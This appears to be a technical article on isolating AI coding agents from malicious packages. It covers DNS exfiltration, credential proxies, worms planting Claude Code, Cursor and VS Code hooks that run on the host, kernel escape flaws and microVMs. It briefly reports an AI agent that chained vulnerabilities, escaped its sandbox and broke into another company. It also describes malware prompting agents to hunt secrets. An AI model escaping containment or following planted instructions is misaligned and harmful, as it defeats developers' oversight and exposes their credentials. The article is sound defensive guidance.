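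DNS needs its own filter. Malware can leak data by looking up a name such as `stolen-data.attacker.example`, because the DNS server will forward the query to the attacker's server, which records it. Terok isn't designed to prevent this. GitHub's firewall for agents limits lookups to trusted DNS servers, by default Google's, and its documentation, *Security Architecture*, presents this as a defence against such leaks. The limit stops malware from contacting the attacker's DNS server directly, but Google's servers would still forward the query. Docker's current product, Docker Sandboxes, runs agents in small virtual machines and has a better solution. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, its DNS resolver applies the same network policy as its proxy, so it can refuse to look up the attacker's domain.

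### Leaks through permitted servers

An allowlist would have blocked several of the recent attacks. The LiteLLM malware sent its data to a look-alike web address, and the TanStack worm used a messaging app's servers, which few projects need. But the Nx malware uploaded its data to GitHub, and the Tensorlake worm used GitHub as its fallback. Most developers have to allow GitHub, and an allowlist can't distinguish the developer's account there from the attacker's.

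Default lists often also include cloud storage, where anyone can rent space. Anthropic's *Cloud environments*, which covers Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's servers, lists `*.amazonaws.com`, `*.googleapis.com` and Cloudflare's file storage among the sites open by default. Docker's *Security model* warns that Docker's defaults contain broad entries such as `*.googleapis.com` and advises removing those a project doesn't need.

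Stricter network rules take more work to set up. Docker's *Local policy* describes three presets: "Open" allows everything, "Balanced" allows common development sites, and "Locked Down" blocks even the model provider, so the agent can't do anything until the developer allows the servers it needs.

The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* describes a compromise that one of the university's software divisions is trying. Each project starts with the Balanced preset and keeps a file of additional allowed domains alongside its code. Colleagues see any new domain when they review changes, whereas they might not notice a rule added on one person's laptop. The project can still access everything that Balanced allows.

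Terok can instead show a desktop notification when it blocks a connection and let the developer decide whether to allow it. This suits a developer at the keyboard, but it has the same weakness as permission prompts. The developer sees where the data would go but not what it contains.

With a git gateway, the developer can also take GitHub off the allowlist, because the agent gets its project from the host. The agent can't read GitHub issues or other projects' source code after that, and packages that download compiled files from GitHub won't install. This is probably worth trying for a project whose dependencies all come from npm. npm's registry has to stay open, though, and a worm with a publishing token can send data out through the registry.

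### Secrets that malware can use but not read

Terok's broker is an example of a credential proxy, a program outside the sandbox that adds the real secret to a request. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a version in which the sandbox holds only the placeholder `proxy-managed`. An article on DZone reports that a search of a Docker sandbox's environment variables for keys, tokens and passwords found nothing, although the agent was making authenticated requests throughout.

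That test shows that malware can't copy the key from there, but it can still send requests through the same proxy. If the secret is a GitHub token, a malicious package could read private repositories or create a public one, if the token allows it. With a model provider's key, the package could run up a bill. Vyskočil and colleagues want to protect the provider from code that uses it for someone else's purposes, but their vault only stops code from stealing the key.

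When Docker's proxy has a credential for a site, it overwrites the login header of requests to that site. If malware tried to upload data to GitHub with the attacker's token, the proxy should replace that token with the developer's, so the data couldn't go to the attacker's private account. But the malware could publish the data in a new public repository in the developer's account, as the Nx malware did. A developer who doesn't need GitHub in the sandbox is safer not storing a token for it.

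A credential proxy is still a large improvement. Access through it ends when the sandbox stops, and the proxy can log each request. After an attack, the developer has to find out what the malware did with the credential, but the attacker has no copy to use later or sell.

The real secret can sometimes get back into the sandbox, for example if a server repeats the request's headers in an error message. For user-defined secrets, Docker's proxy masks the value in responses, even in some encoded forms, but Docker says this can't catch every case. Add-ons for Docker Sandboxes can also turn off the protection for logins, which lets the real token into the sandbox.

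Docker Sandboxes forward the developer's SSH agent by default, so malware could use it to create commits with the developer's valid signature. Developers who don't use SSH or signed commits in the sandbox should turn forwarding off with the setting `ssh.agentForwardingEnabled`.

### Short-lived and narrow tokens

Narrow permissions limit the damage malware can do with any credential it can use. An expiry date helps mainly against thieves who store or sell tokens. It does little against malware that acts immediately, as the TanStack attacker did with a short-lived publishing token.

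Terok can create a separate SSH key for each project, which the developer registers with that project's repository. If the agent only needs to download code, the key should be read-only. 21st.dev's *Security & limits* describes sandboxes that receive a short-lived token, which works only at the proxy and gives access only to a specified set of stored credentials.

Docker can fetch a secret from a password manager or a command whenever the proxy needs it. By default, the proxy keeps its copy of a standard service's secret for 55 minutes, but discarding that copy doesn't make the token expire. Docker's GitHub example uses `gh auth token`, which returns the token of GitHub's command-line tool. That token usually covers all the developer's repositories. A separate token for one repository takes longer to set up but gives malware much less access.

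Docker's instructions for installing private packages from GitHub Packages also put a placeholder in npm's settings, which the proxy replaces with the real token. The token needs at least permission to read packages, but the instructions again use `gh auth token` to supply it. A token that can only read packages would be safer, because a worm couldn't use it to publish infected versions.

### Docker Sandboxes and Claude Code's cloud sessions

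Docker Sandboxes run on the developer's own computer, while Claude Code's cloud sessions run in virtual machines at Anthropic. Both use credential proxies, but Anthropic's proxy also restricts what the agent can do on GitHub.

| | Docker Sandboxes | Claude Code's cloud sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the real secrets | The host's keychain, or a private file on Linux machines without one | Anthropic's servers |
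| GitHub credential in the sandbox | A placeholder | A stand-in with limited scope |
| Limits on GitHub requests | Those of the token | API access to the session's repositories only; no branch deletions, tags or GraphQL |
| Other API keys | The proxy adds them for chosen servers | The proxy adds them for chosen servers |
| `.env` file that Git ignores | Readable if it is in the shared project folder | Normally absent, because the session starts from a fresh clone |

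The limits in a cloud session would probably have stopped the Nx malware from creating a public repository in the victim's account. They also stop the `gh pr` and `gh issue` commands in GitHub's command-line tool from working, because those commands use GraphQL, one of GitHub's two programming interfaces. Anthropic's proxy blocks the deletion of branches but lets the agent push to any branch, so malware could change the main branch unless the developer has protected it on GitHub.

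The proxy also doesn't limit which repositories a person can open in a new session. In Classmethod's *What I learned from using Claude Code on the web for a bit*, the writer restricted Anthropic's GitHub app to four repositories but could still start sessions with other repositories. Companies have to set this limit through each person's GitHub permissions.

The project folder is the easiest place on a developer's machine to overlook a secret. In a Docker sandbox, the Nx malware's search would have found nothing in the developer's home directory, but it could have found a `.env` file in the project, which the agent can read according to Docker's documentation. Docker is therefore only partly right to argue, in an article, that the search would have found nothing. Docker's clone mode gives the agent a private copy of the repository to work on, but the agent can still read the file because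 Docker also mounts the original folder read-only.

In cloud sessions, the usual mistake is to put a secret in an environment variable. For example, setting `GH_TOKEN` in the session's settings puts the real token in the virtual machine, where any package can read it. Anthropic recommends a network secret instead, which its proxy adds to requests to servers the developer has chosen. Adding a network secret also lets the session reach those servers, even if the network settings would otherwise block them. The proxy never adds these secrets to requests to npm's registry or PyPI, so a worm can't use them to publish there.

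Developers can install software for cloud sessions through a setup script, which runs before Claude Code starts. A malicious package's install script can't use environment variables or network secrets at that point, because the variables aren't set and the proxy doesn't yet add the secrets. But Anthropic normally saves the resulting file system and reuses it for new sessions for about seven days. The install script can therefore plant a file that runs in those later sessions, when the secrets are available.

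## How can damage return to the host through the project folder?

A sandbox normally has to leave the project folder writable so the agent can work. The developer later opens, builds and commits the same folder outside the sandbox, with access to every key and token in their account. If malware in the sandbox has changed a file that one of those steps executes, the malware runs on the host without breaking any sandbox restriction. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) found this pattern in almost all the escapes they reproduced in four coding agents. The vendors have since fixed most of these escapes.

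### Project files that run code

| File in the project | What starts it on the host | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| `.git/hooks` | Commits, pushes and other Git actions | Nothing |
| `.git/config` | Many Git commands, because it can name helper programs or another hooks folder | Nothing |
| `.vscode/tasks.json` | Opening the folder in VS Code | Folder trust, and a setting that is off by default |
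| `.claude/settings.json`, `.gemini/settings.json` | Starting Claude Code or Gemini CLI | Folder trust |
| `.cursor/rules` | Cursor's agent reading an instruction to run something | The model's judgement |
| `package.json`, `Makefile`, `Gemfile` | Building, testing or installing | Nothing |
| `node_modules` | Any program that imports a package | Nothing |
| `Vagrantfile` | Most `vagrant` commands | Nothing |

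Some of these files are programs, though they look like lists of settings. A `Gemfile` lists the packages of a Ruby project, but it is written in Ruby, and the package manager Bundler runs it every time it loads the file. A `Vagrantfile`, also written in Ruby, describes a virtual machine for the tool Vagrant. Vagrant shares the project folder with that machine, so code inside can edit the `Vagrantfile` and, as Illuminated Computing puts it, "leave a surprise" for the next `vagrant` command, which runs the file on the host, outside the virtual machine's protection.

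Installed dependencies can run before the developer builds anything. For example, the VS Code extension for ESLint, a program that checks JavaScript for mistakes, tries to run the `eslint` module it finds in the opened folder, according to Lightrun's *General Discussion on Workspace Trust Feature*. If malware in the sandbox has altered that module, opening the project in the editor may be enough to run the altered code.

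### How the 2026 worms used these files

SafeDep's *Configuration Files That Run Code* examines Miasma, a worm that affected 121 source repositories. In one, a single commit changed six files. One file contained the malware, and the other five started it from Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, VS Code or the project's test command. The commit message described a routine dependency update, and the listed author was GitHub's automation.

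A second worm began on 4 August 2026, when an attacker took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a JavaScript storage library. The worm's install script doesn't run under npm 12. But according to WorkOS's *The npm worm that installs itself into your coding agent* (2026), the worm also committed five files to up to 50 branches of each repository it could reach. These included settings that run the malware when someone opens the project in VS Code or starts a Claude Code session there.

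Uninstalling the infected package leaves these files in place, along with their own copy of the malware. A colleague who has never installed the package gets them with the next `git pull`. Cleaning the main branch doesn't protect someone who switches to an older branch, so WorkOS recommends searching every branch.

OpenSourceMalware's *Mini Shai-Hulud weaponizes tasks.json files* traces the worms' editor trick to an earlier campaign linked to North Korea, which researchers have documented in more than 1,900 public repositories. Tenable's *AI coding assistant agent harness attacks* reports that Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma also search the home directory for AI agents' settings files. A container hides the developer's own settings from that search, but not the settings stored in the agent's settings volume.

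If the sandbox has no GitHub token, a worm like these can't push to other branches, but it can still write the same files to the mounted project. If the developer then commits all changes and pushes them, they spread the worm with their own credentials.

### Blocking writes to sensitive paths

NVIDIA considers it mandatory to stop agents from changing configuration files, even inside the project. Its AI Red Team doesn't want developers to be able to approve exceptions, so developers would have to edit these files by hand.

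In a container, adding `-v /home/agent/shop/.vscode:/workspace/.vscode:ro` to the earlier Podman command protects the editor's settings by mounting their folder read-only. The folder has to exist first, because otherwise there is nothing to mount and malware can create it.

Write-protecting only `.git/hooks` doesn't stop malware from adding a hook, because it can rename `.git`, copy it back under the old name and add the hook to the copy. Renaming `.git`, like deleting a file in a shared folder, depends on write permission for the parent folder. Mounting all of `.git` read-only prevents this, because Linux doesn't let a process in the container rename a mount point. The agent then can't commit, but that doesn't matter if the developer makes the commits anyway.

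Anthropic's sandbox runtime comes with a deny list. At the top of the project, Anthropic lists Git's hooks and configuration, `.mcp.json`, shell start-up files and the folders for Claude Code's commands and agents. The list works differently on the two systems:

| | macOS | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| When the runtime applies the list | At each write | Once, at launch |
| Top of the project | Covered | Covered |
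| Repositories deeper in the project | Covered | Only those that a shallow scan finds at launch |
| Repositories created during the session | Covered | Not covered |

The Linux gap matters when an agent downloads source code. Suppose it clones a plugin into the project to fix one of the plugin's bugs. Malware running later in the session can add a hook to the plugin's new `.git` folder, and the hook will run when the developer commits the fix on the host.

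Anthropic's list for the runtime also doesn't include `.claude/settings.json`, the file that both worms planted. Claude Code also needs write access to its folder in the home directory, and a hook planted there would run outside the sandbox if the developer then starts Claude Code normally. Anthropic recommends denying writes to the remaining configuration paths with `denyWrite`, which overrides any permission to write.

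Claude Code's built-in sandbox for shell commands protects more. Anthropic lists the project's Claude settings, `.vscode`, `.idea` and Git's hooks and configuration as protected, and developers can't exempt any of them individually. The sandbox also stops commands from creating files that would make Git treat the project folder itself as a repository, with a configuration the attacker chose. These protections make `git merge` fail if it has to replace a protected file. Claude may then offer to repeat the merge outside the sandbox, and developers should check what the merge would change before agreeing.

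Cursor protects a similar set of files but leaves `.cursor/rules` writable, and Miasma used a rule in that folder to make the agent run a malicious script. Cursor's agent would normally run the script in Cursor's sandbox, so such a rule is less dangerous than a Git hook.

None of these lists can include the source code, the tests or the build scripts, because editing them is the agent's job.

### Workspace trust

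VS Code asks developers whether they trust a folder before running code from it. According to VS Code's *Workspace Trust*, an unfamiliar folder now opens in Restricted Mode, where the developer can read and edit files but VS Code disables or limits agents, the terminal, tasks, debugging and many extensions. VS Code also turned off automatic tasks by default, even in trusted folders, according to its *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026). WorkOS notes that VS Code asks once per project whether to allow these tasks, and many developers have probably agreed for their own repositories.

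In VS Code, trust applies to a folder and persists even if its contents change. VS Code's *Workspace Trust* (2021), which introduced the feature, says that after users trust a folder, "we're not going to bug you again". A developer has usually trusted their own project long before an agent installs a compromised package in it. Trusting a parent folder such as `~/code` covers every project inside, including any that an agent clones there later.

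A VS Code team member quoted in *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (Visual Studio Magazine, 2026) argued that trusting a malicious folder leaves the user vulnerable even with automatic tasks turned off. Extensions such as ESLint also run code from the folder.

Claude Code and Gemini CLI also prompt the user to trust a folder the first time a session starts there. SafeDep found that Gemini CLI warns again when a hook's command changes, while Claude Code runs the new command without prompting. Claude Code also skips the trust check when a script runs it non-interactively with `claude -p`.

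Workspace trust is more useful if the agent's copy of a project stays untrusted. The developer can keep these copies in a separate folder that is not inside a trusted one, and read them in Restricted Mode.

### A separate clone as quarantine

When a developer uses Git to fetch from another clone, they receive its commits but not its hooks, configuration or uncommitted files. Projects normally exclude `node_modules` from Git, so altered dependencies aren't transferred either.

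In clone mode, Docker Sandboxes keep the agent's copy of the repository separate from the developer's. According to Docker, the developer fetches the agent's commits through an extra Git remote in the host repository and can inspect them before merging. Fetching doesn't run anything from the new commits, because Git doesn't yet put their files in the working folder. Terok's git gateway and Illuminated Computing's two accounts separate the copies in much the same way. Docker's *Workspace trust* describes the option of working on a separate branch in the same folder as a convenience, not a security boundary, because the agent still has the full repository.

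Copying the project without a sandbox also offers little protection from a malicious package. Ark, a research agent in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), works on a temporary copy and asks the developer to approve a patch before applying it to the original. Its file tools can't reach files outside the copy, but Ark runs the project's tests on the developer's machine. The safeguards described in the paper don't restrict what a dependency does once the tests import it, so a malicious dependency could presumably change the original directly.

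The agent's commits are the only way out of the quarantine. They can carry anything to the host, including an editor task, a Claude Code hook or a changed test command, so somebody still has to read them.

### What a review misses

Docker advises treating files changed in a sandbox like a pull request from a stranger. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* recommends committing before the agent starts, so the developer can compare the agent's changes with a clean version.

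In a shared folder, `git diff` can miss changes made by a compromised package because it leaves out Git's hooks, ignored files and new files that the developer hasn't added yet. Running Git there can also be dangerous, because `.git/config` can name a program for Git to start when it looks for changed files. Many shells run Git to show the current branch in the prompt, so entering the folder could start that program. It is safer to read `.git/config` and list `.git/hooks` from outside the project before using Git in it. A developer who fetches the changes into their own clone avoids this problem.

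The worms also disguised their changes. In the keyv attack, the VS Code task started a script in Claude's folder, and the Claude Code hook started one in VS Code's folder, so neither file looked complete by itself. The commits listed `claude` as the author and had the message "chore: update config", which wouldn't stand out in a project where agents update settings. WorkOS recommends reviewing changes to `.claude`, `.vscode` and `.github/workflows` under the same rules as source code. The `.github/workflows` folder defines the project's automated builds, which often have access to publishing tokens.

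Nobody can review `node_modules` by eye, but deleting it and reinstalling on the host removes any changes that malware made to other packages. If the lockfile lists a compromised release, however, npm installs that release again. Its checksum will match because the malicious code was in the published version. Upgrading may not help either. According to WorkOS, the newest version of most packages affected by the keyv attack was still compromised two days later.

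Some dependency folders also share files with the rest of the disk. Docker warns that if a project file is a hard link to a file elsewhere, an agent that edits the project file also changes the other one. The package manager pnpm often fills `node_modules` with hard links to a store that all of a developer's projects use. If pnpm installed the packages on the host, malware in one project's sandbox could alter the dependencies of other projects.

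### The next morning

Suppose a developer mounts the project folder `/home/dev/shop` in a container with write access. The agent adds a date library whose newest release is compromised, then runs tests that import the library and start the malware. The malware finds no SSH keys, so it alters the `eslint` module in `node_modules`, adds an editor task to `.vscode/tasks.json` and writes a pre-commit hook. Its processes end when the container stops.

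The next morning, the developer opens the folder, which they trusted months ago, in VS Code on the host. The new task doesn't start because automatic tasks are off, but the ESLint extension loads the altered module. The malware now runs with the developer's rights and can copy the SSH keys. Without the extension, the same would happen at the first commit.

| Countermeasure | Altered `eslint` module | Editor task | Git hook |
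|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only mounts over `.vscode` and `.git` | Runs | Malware can't write it | Malware can't write it |
| Automatic tasks off | Runs | Doesn't start | Runs |
| Restricted Mode | Doesn't run | Doesn't start | Runs if the developer commits from another terminal |
| Separate clone | Stays in the sandbox | Arrives only if the agent commits it | Stays in the sandbox |
| Reading `git diff` first | Missed | Visible if Git tracks the file | Missed |
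| Reinstalling `node_modules` on the host | Removed | Remains | Remains |

A separate clone protects the host best, but the agent's commit would also add the date library to `package.json` and the lockfile, which would look harmless to an ordinary reviewer. If the developer merges the commit, installs the dependencies on the host and runs the tests there, the malware will run even without the three planted files.

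The developer can avoid this by continuing to run the project in the sandbox after the agent has finished. If they open it as a dev container, VS Code also runs the ESLint extension inside the container, so the altered module can reach only what the agent could reach. The `.devcontainer` folder then needs the same write protection as `.vscode`.

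## When is a shared kernel not enough, and what does stronger isolation cost?

The precautions so far assume that malware can't escape the sandbox, and on Linux most of them depend on the same kernel. The kernel checks UIDs for a separate account, separates namespaces for bubblewrap and containers, and enforces Landlock and seccomp rules. Malware that exploits a kernel flaw to become root on the host can bypass all of these at once.

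### The kernel flaws of 2026

Several flaws of this kind became public between April and July 2026. The first, Copy Fail, led Docker to block the kernel's cryptographic sockets in its default filter. The kernel keeps recently used files in the page cache, a part of memory that all programs share. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker who could already run code on a machine could use Copy Fail to change the cached copies of programs that run with root's rights. The attacker needed only permission to read those programs, so a read-only mount probably wouldn't have helped.

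Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws made public eight days later, allows the same kind of change through two other parts of the kernel, IPsec, which encrypts VPN traffic, and RxRPC, a protocol used by a distributed file system (InfoQ, 2026). Reviewers had examined this code for years, but InfoQ suspects that they mostly checked whether the encryption was sound and rarely asked whether the kernel should be writing to that memory. Systems that had blocked the feature behind Copy Fail, the usual workaround, were still vulnerable to Dirty Frag, according to a warning quoted in The Hacker News (2026).

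| Flaw | Public since | What an attacker gains | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) | 29 April | Root | None for end users at first |
| Dirty Frag (CVE-2026-43284, CVE-2026-43500) | 7 May | Root, and possibly a way out of containers | New kernels for Ubuntu 18.04 to 26.04 |
| Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300) | By 13 May | Root | Needed further changes after the Dirty Frag patches |
| DirtyClone (CVE-2026-43503) | 23 May | Root | First Ubuntu updates on 2 June |
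| ipv6_frag_escape (CVE-2026-53362) | 1 July | Root on the host from inside a container | All released for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 by 14 July |

Ubuntu's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* (2026) first explained how to disable the affected kernel modules and later announced the fixed kernels. The published exploit works on machines without containers. Ubuntu says the flaws may also help code escape from a container, but no exploit for that was public when it wrote the notice. The University of Cologne (2026) warned its users that Fragnesia, a variant, needed additional fixes. DirtyClone affects the same parts of the kernel. Stanescu (2026) reports in *DirtyClone Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability fixes available* that Ubuntu released its first updates for DirtyClone more than three weeks before the security company JFrog published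 its research.

The July flaw is the most direct threat to containers. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) explains that a user inside a container could become root on the host and bypass SELinux. The attacker must be able to create a network namespace, and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 lets ordinary users do this by default.

Red Hat's temporary workaround was to turn off user namespaces for ordinary users. *RHSB-2026-003 Networking subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) suggests the same for Dirty Frag, for people who need IPsec. But this also breaks rootless Podman and some other sandboxes, and Red Hat advises people who depend on those to prioritise the updated kernel. A narrower remedy is to run bubblewrap with `--unshare-user --disable-userns`, which stops programs inside the sandbox from creating further user namespaces while bubblewrap itself still works.

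A kernel update takes effect only after the machine restarts. Ubuntu installs security updates automatically every 24 hours by default, but a laptop that its owner puts to sleep and never restarts can stay vulnerable for weeks. The command `uname -r` shows which kernel is running. On Ubuntu 24.04 with its standard kernel, the Dirty Frag fixes arrived in version 6.8.0-124.124.

The programs that set up containers can have flaws too. In November 2025, versions 1.2.8 and 1.3.3 of runc, which Docker uses to start containers, fixed three flaws that could let an attacker break out to the host using a malicious image or container configuration. These flaws affect container startup, so they matter most if the agent can build images or start its own containers.

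### Has package malware used them?

Attackers have used the kernel flaws, though apparently not much. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) warned on 1 May that a working exploit for Copy Fail was already circulating, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Microsoft had seen only limited use by then, mostly people testing the published exploit. It later saw signs of attackers experimenting with Dirty Frag, according to *Linux bitten by second severe vulnerability in as many weeks*. The Dirty Frag exploit works the same way every time on almost all distributions and doesn't crash the machine.

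An attacker can use these flaws only if they can already run code on the machine, and a compromised package lets them do that. InfoQ quotes the security company Sysdig, which advises defenders to assume that anyone who can run code on an unpatched Linux system can quickly gain root access.

Still, the package malware of 2026 seems to have worked without exploiting kernel flaws. The Miasma worm, which infected the Red Hat packages in June, tried to become root on automated build machines. Microsoft (2026) found that it added a rule letting the build account use `sudo` without a password. It then used those rights to interfere with security products.

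A related campaign that month infected Python packages and ran with the user's ordinary rights. According to StepSecurity, the malware installed background services under the user's account and turned on lingering so they would keep running after logout. It read the memory of build processes with the same UID and used the victim's SSH keys to copy itself to other machines.

IronWorm, another piece of npm malware from June, hid itself with a rootkit loaded into the kernel, according to The Hacker News' *IronWorm and New Miasma Worm Variant Hit npm in Supply Chain Attacks* (2026). Loading a kernel rootkit normally requires root privileges, but malware gets them without exploiting a vulnerability when someone installs the package as root.

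None of these reports describes a kernel exploit. This is weak evidence that no package has used one, because malware with root access can hide its traces. Such exploits may also become more common. Attackers have so far found plenty to steal with a developer's ordinary rights, but if more developers keep their keys out of the sandbox, attackers will have more reason to add a public kernel exploit to a worm.

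An AI agent might also escape its sandbox by itself. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, cites an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, when one of its agent systems chained several vulnerabilities, escaped from its sandbox and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The Nx malware had already used victims' own agents to search for secrets, and a later version could prompt those agents to look for a way out of the sandbox.

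A container is therefore probably enough protection against the package malware seen so far if the developer keeps the kernel up to date. A separate kernel is worth the trouble when kernel updates come late, when the machine holds something an attacker would make a special effort to reach, or when the agent needs Docker.

### gVisor and microVMs

gVisor, which Google developed, keeps most of the host's kernel out of a container's reach. It is a program that acts as the container's kernel. When a process in the container asks to open a file or a connection, gVisor intercepts the system call and handles it in its own code. gVisor needs the host's kernel for some of this work, but it restricts itself to a limited set of calls. Malware would normally need a flaw in gVisor and then a second one in the host's kernel. Dirty Frag would probably have been out of reach, because gVisor has its own network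 code.

gVisor's interception of system calls takes time, which slows jobs like a large `npm install` that create thousands of small files. gVisor also doesn't support everything Linux does, so some programs fail. Docker can use it on Linux in place of the usual runtime. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) mentions that Modal, a cloud company, runs agents on gVisor.

A microVM has its own complete kernel. The processor's virtualization features keep the guest's memory separate from the host's, and a program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, gives the guest a few simple virtual devices, such as a disk and a network card. Malware that exploits Dirty Frag in the guest becomes root there and would still need another flaw, in the monitor or the virtualization layer, to reach the host. Such flaws are sometimes found, but the monitor exposes much less code than a full Linux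 kernel.

On a Linux machine with hardware virtualization, `podman run --runtime krun` runs a container from an ordinary image inside its own small virtual machine, or microVM. Options that depend on the host's kernel may behave differently there, so a developer who adds `--runtime krun` to the earlier Podman command should recheck file ownership and limits.

| Set-up on Linux | What handles the package's system calls | What malware needs to reach the host |
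|---|---|---|
| Separate account, bubblewrap or container | The host's kernel | One suitable kernel flaw |
| gVisor | gVisor, with limited help from the host's kernel | A flaw in gVisor, and usually a second one in the kernel |
| MicroVM | The guest's own kernel | A flaw in the monitor or the virtualization layer |

### Why Docker chose microVMs

Docker (2026) moved its Sandboxes to microVMs on 30 January 2026, at first for macOS and Windows, and by May also for Linux. Docker wrote its own virtual machine monitor, which uses the virtualization built into each operating system.

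Docker chose microVMs for its sandboxes mainly because coding agents often need Docker themselves. An agent in an ordinary container can build images only if it has access to the host's Docker socket, which amounts to root on the host, or if its container runs with extra privileges. In a Docker sandbox, each microVM has its own Docker Engine. When the agent runs `docker build`, the command goes to that engine, which has no access to the host's containers. For a project whose tests start a database with Docker, the need to run Docker is a more immediate reason to use a microVM than the kernel flaws are.

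The agent can use `sudo` inside the microVM, so it can install a database library with the distribution's package manager, which wasn't possible under bubblewrap. Docker places few restrictions on the agent inside the microVM because the microVM's boundary is supposed to contain any damage.

Network access is more tightly restricted. Web traffic has to go through Docker's proxy, and other connections, such as SSH, need a rule for the exact address and port. These restrictions would have hindered the June malware that spread over SSH, even though Docker forwards the developer's SSH agent by default.

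Docker recommends containers for supervised agents and microVMs for unsupervised ones. The distinction makes sense for the agent's own mistakes, which a person may catch. It is less convincing for compromised packages, because a developer who approves `npm install` doesn't see the malicious code.

### Start-up, memory and build times

The best-known figures for microVMs come from Firecracker, the monitor that Amazon uses for its Lambda service. Docker cites them as a start-up time of 125 milliseconds and a memory overhead of less than 5 MB. These figures are for a very small guest. The agent, compilers and tests need as much memory as they would elsewhere, plus some for the guest's kernel and, in Docker's case, a second Docker Engine. Docker notes that the figures aren't its own and says only that its sandboxes start in seconds. A delay of seconds hardly matters in a session of several hours,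 but the delays add up for a tool that creates dozens of sandboxes a minute.

Docker's article also reports one test, an uncached `docker build` of the same website on the host and in a sandbox. The build took 1 minute 45 seconds on the host and 1 minute 29 seconds in the sandbox. The article attributes the difference to normal variation and concludes that the microVM adds almost no overhead.

The test can't show Linux users how much slower a microVM is than a container that runs directly on their kernel, because it ran on a Mac with an Apple processor. Docker on such a Mac runs ordinary containers in a Linux virtual machine, so both builds ran in a virtual machine. The result is still good news for Mac users, who already have the overhead of virtualization when they use Docker.

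One of the website's dependencies expected 4 KB memory pages, while the sandbox used 16 KB pages. The build finished, but a clean-up step then reported an error, and finding the cause took half an hour. Sandboxes also don't share downloaded images, so three projects that use the same database image each store a copy.

### Containers on a Mac

Prasakis notes that container sandboxes on macOS run inside a Linux virtual machine supplied by Docker Desktop, Colima or Podman. Malware that used Dirty Frag to escape such a container would have root in that virtual machine, but would still have to escape the virtual machine to reach macOS. This makes an ordinary container on a Mac safer against Linux kernel flaws than the same container on Linux.

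Sharing one virtual machine among all the containers protects projects less than giving each its own microVM, though, because malware that became root in the shared machine could read the other projects' containers. Container programs for the Mac also usually give the virtual machine access to the Mac's home directories, so that developers can mount any folder. Malware with root access in the virtual machine could therefore probably read the SSH keys without exploiting a flaw in macOS. Developers can reduce the risk by limiting the shared folders in the program's settings to those they use for agents.

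Seatbelt sandboxes on a Mac share the macOS kernel, although they have no Linux kernel to attack. Prasakis leaves open whether a microVM is safer than Seatbelt, because the answer depends on the threat and on how well each is built.

### What a virtual machine doesn't change

Suppose a compromised package runs in a Docker sandbox with the "Balanced" network preset and the project folder shared with the host:

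| Payload action | Result |
|---|---|
| Read secrets | Fails for the home directory and the keys held by the proxy; works for the project, including `.env` |
| Send them out | Limited to allowed sites, some of which accept uploads from anyone |
| Republish itself | Fails unless the malware finds a publishing token or the proxy adds one |
| Plant files that run later | Works in the project folder and inside the virtual machine |
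| Start a background service | Works inside the virtual machine while it runs |
| Delete files | Limited to the project folder and the virtual machine |

The earlier Podman container gave much the same results, except that its network was open. The separate kernel makes an escape harder, but the package can still use everything the developer has deliberately provided. Anthropic calls a dedicated virtual machine the strongest form of separation, but its warnings about network access and writable project folders also apply to virtual machines.

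Docker has been inconsistent about whether agents can harm the user's computer. Its January announcement said of agents, "Since they can't harm your computer, let them run free." Its May article corrects this at length and treats the shared folder as a bigger weakness than the network rules.

Unlike the earlier Podman container, Docker Sandboxes, which are microVMs, preserve installed packages and shell settings across restarts. This is convenient, but it also preserves any command that malware has planted in the shell's start-up file, so the developer has to delete the whole sandbox after an attack.

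### Why many developers use no sandbox

Before developing SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs, Prasakis surveyed developers online about what kept them from using existing sandboxes. Of the 80 respondents, 68 used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2 percent) were using a sandbox, 7 (10.3 percent) had stopped using one, and 35 (51.5 percent) had never used one.

The 33 current and former users reported these difficulties, and could choose several:

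| Difficulty | People |
|---|---|
| Setting up tools, logins and settings from scratch | 8 |
| Getting ports, `localhost` or the network to work | 8 |
| Sharing files with the host | 7 |
| Managing several sandboxes | 5 |
| Installing the sandbox in the first place | 5 |
| Slowness | 4 |
| Crashes | 3 |

Nine of the 26 current users had no significant difficulties, but six of the seven former users said the security wasn't worth the effort.

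The 35 people who had never used a sandbox gave other reasons. Twenty-one had never considered it, 11 didn't know of a good option, nine doubted that it was worth the effort, seven thought their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient, and only four had looked into it and found it too difficult. These answers suggest that many developers have never thought about sandboxing, whereas Prasakis treats usability as the main obstacle. An easier sandbox wouldn't reach those developers unless it came with the agent and was on by default, as it is in Codex.

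Prasakis recruited people for this informal survey through a professional network, a startup community in Zurich and a university course, and a third of the agent users worked in security. Prasakis therefore expects the real share of sandbox users to be well below 38.2 percent. That is plausible, although some of the seven who relied on a built-in sandbox may not have counted it as using a sandbox.

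### SideKernel and its competitors

SideKernel starts a microVM when the developer types `sidekernel` in a project folder. It mounts that folder, copies in Claude Code's skills and plugins, and makes any port that opens in the sandbox available on the Mac. A proxy on the host holds the Claude login. These features remove the three most common difficulties, but Prasakis accepts some risks. Malware in the sandbox can offer a harmful service on the Mac's `localhost`. SideKernel's `save` command also carries installed packages into later sandboxes, so if a developer saves after installing a compromised package, the malware may spread to other projects.

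Prasakis then compared SideKernel with the other microVM sandboxes for Macs in 23 tests, each of which asked whether a tool had a built-in way to do something:

| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5) | Set-up (9) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
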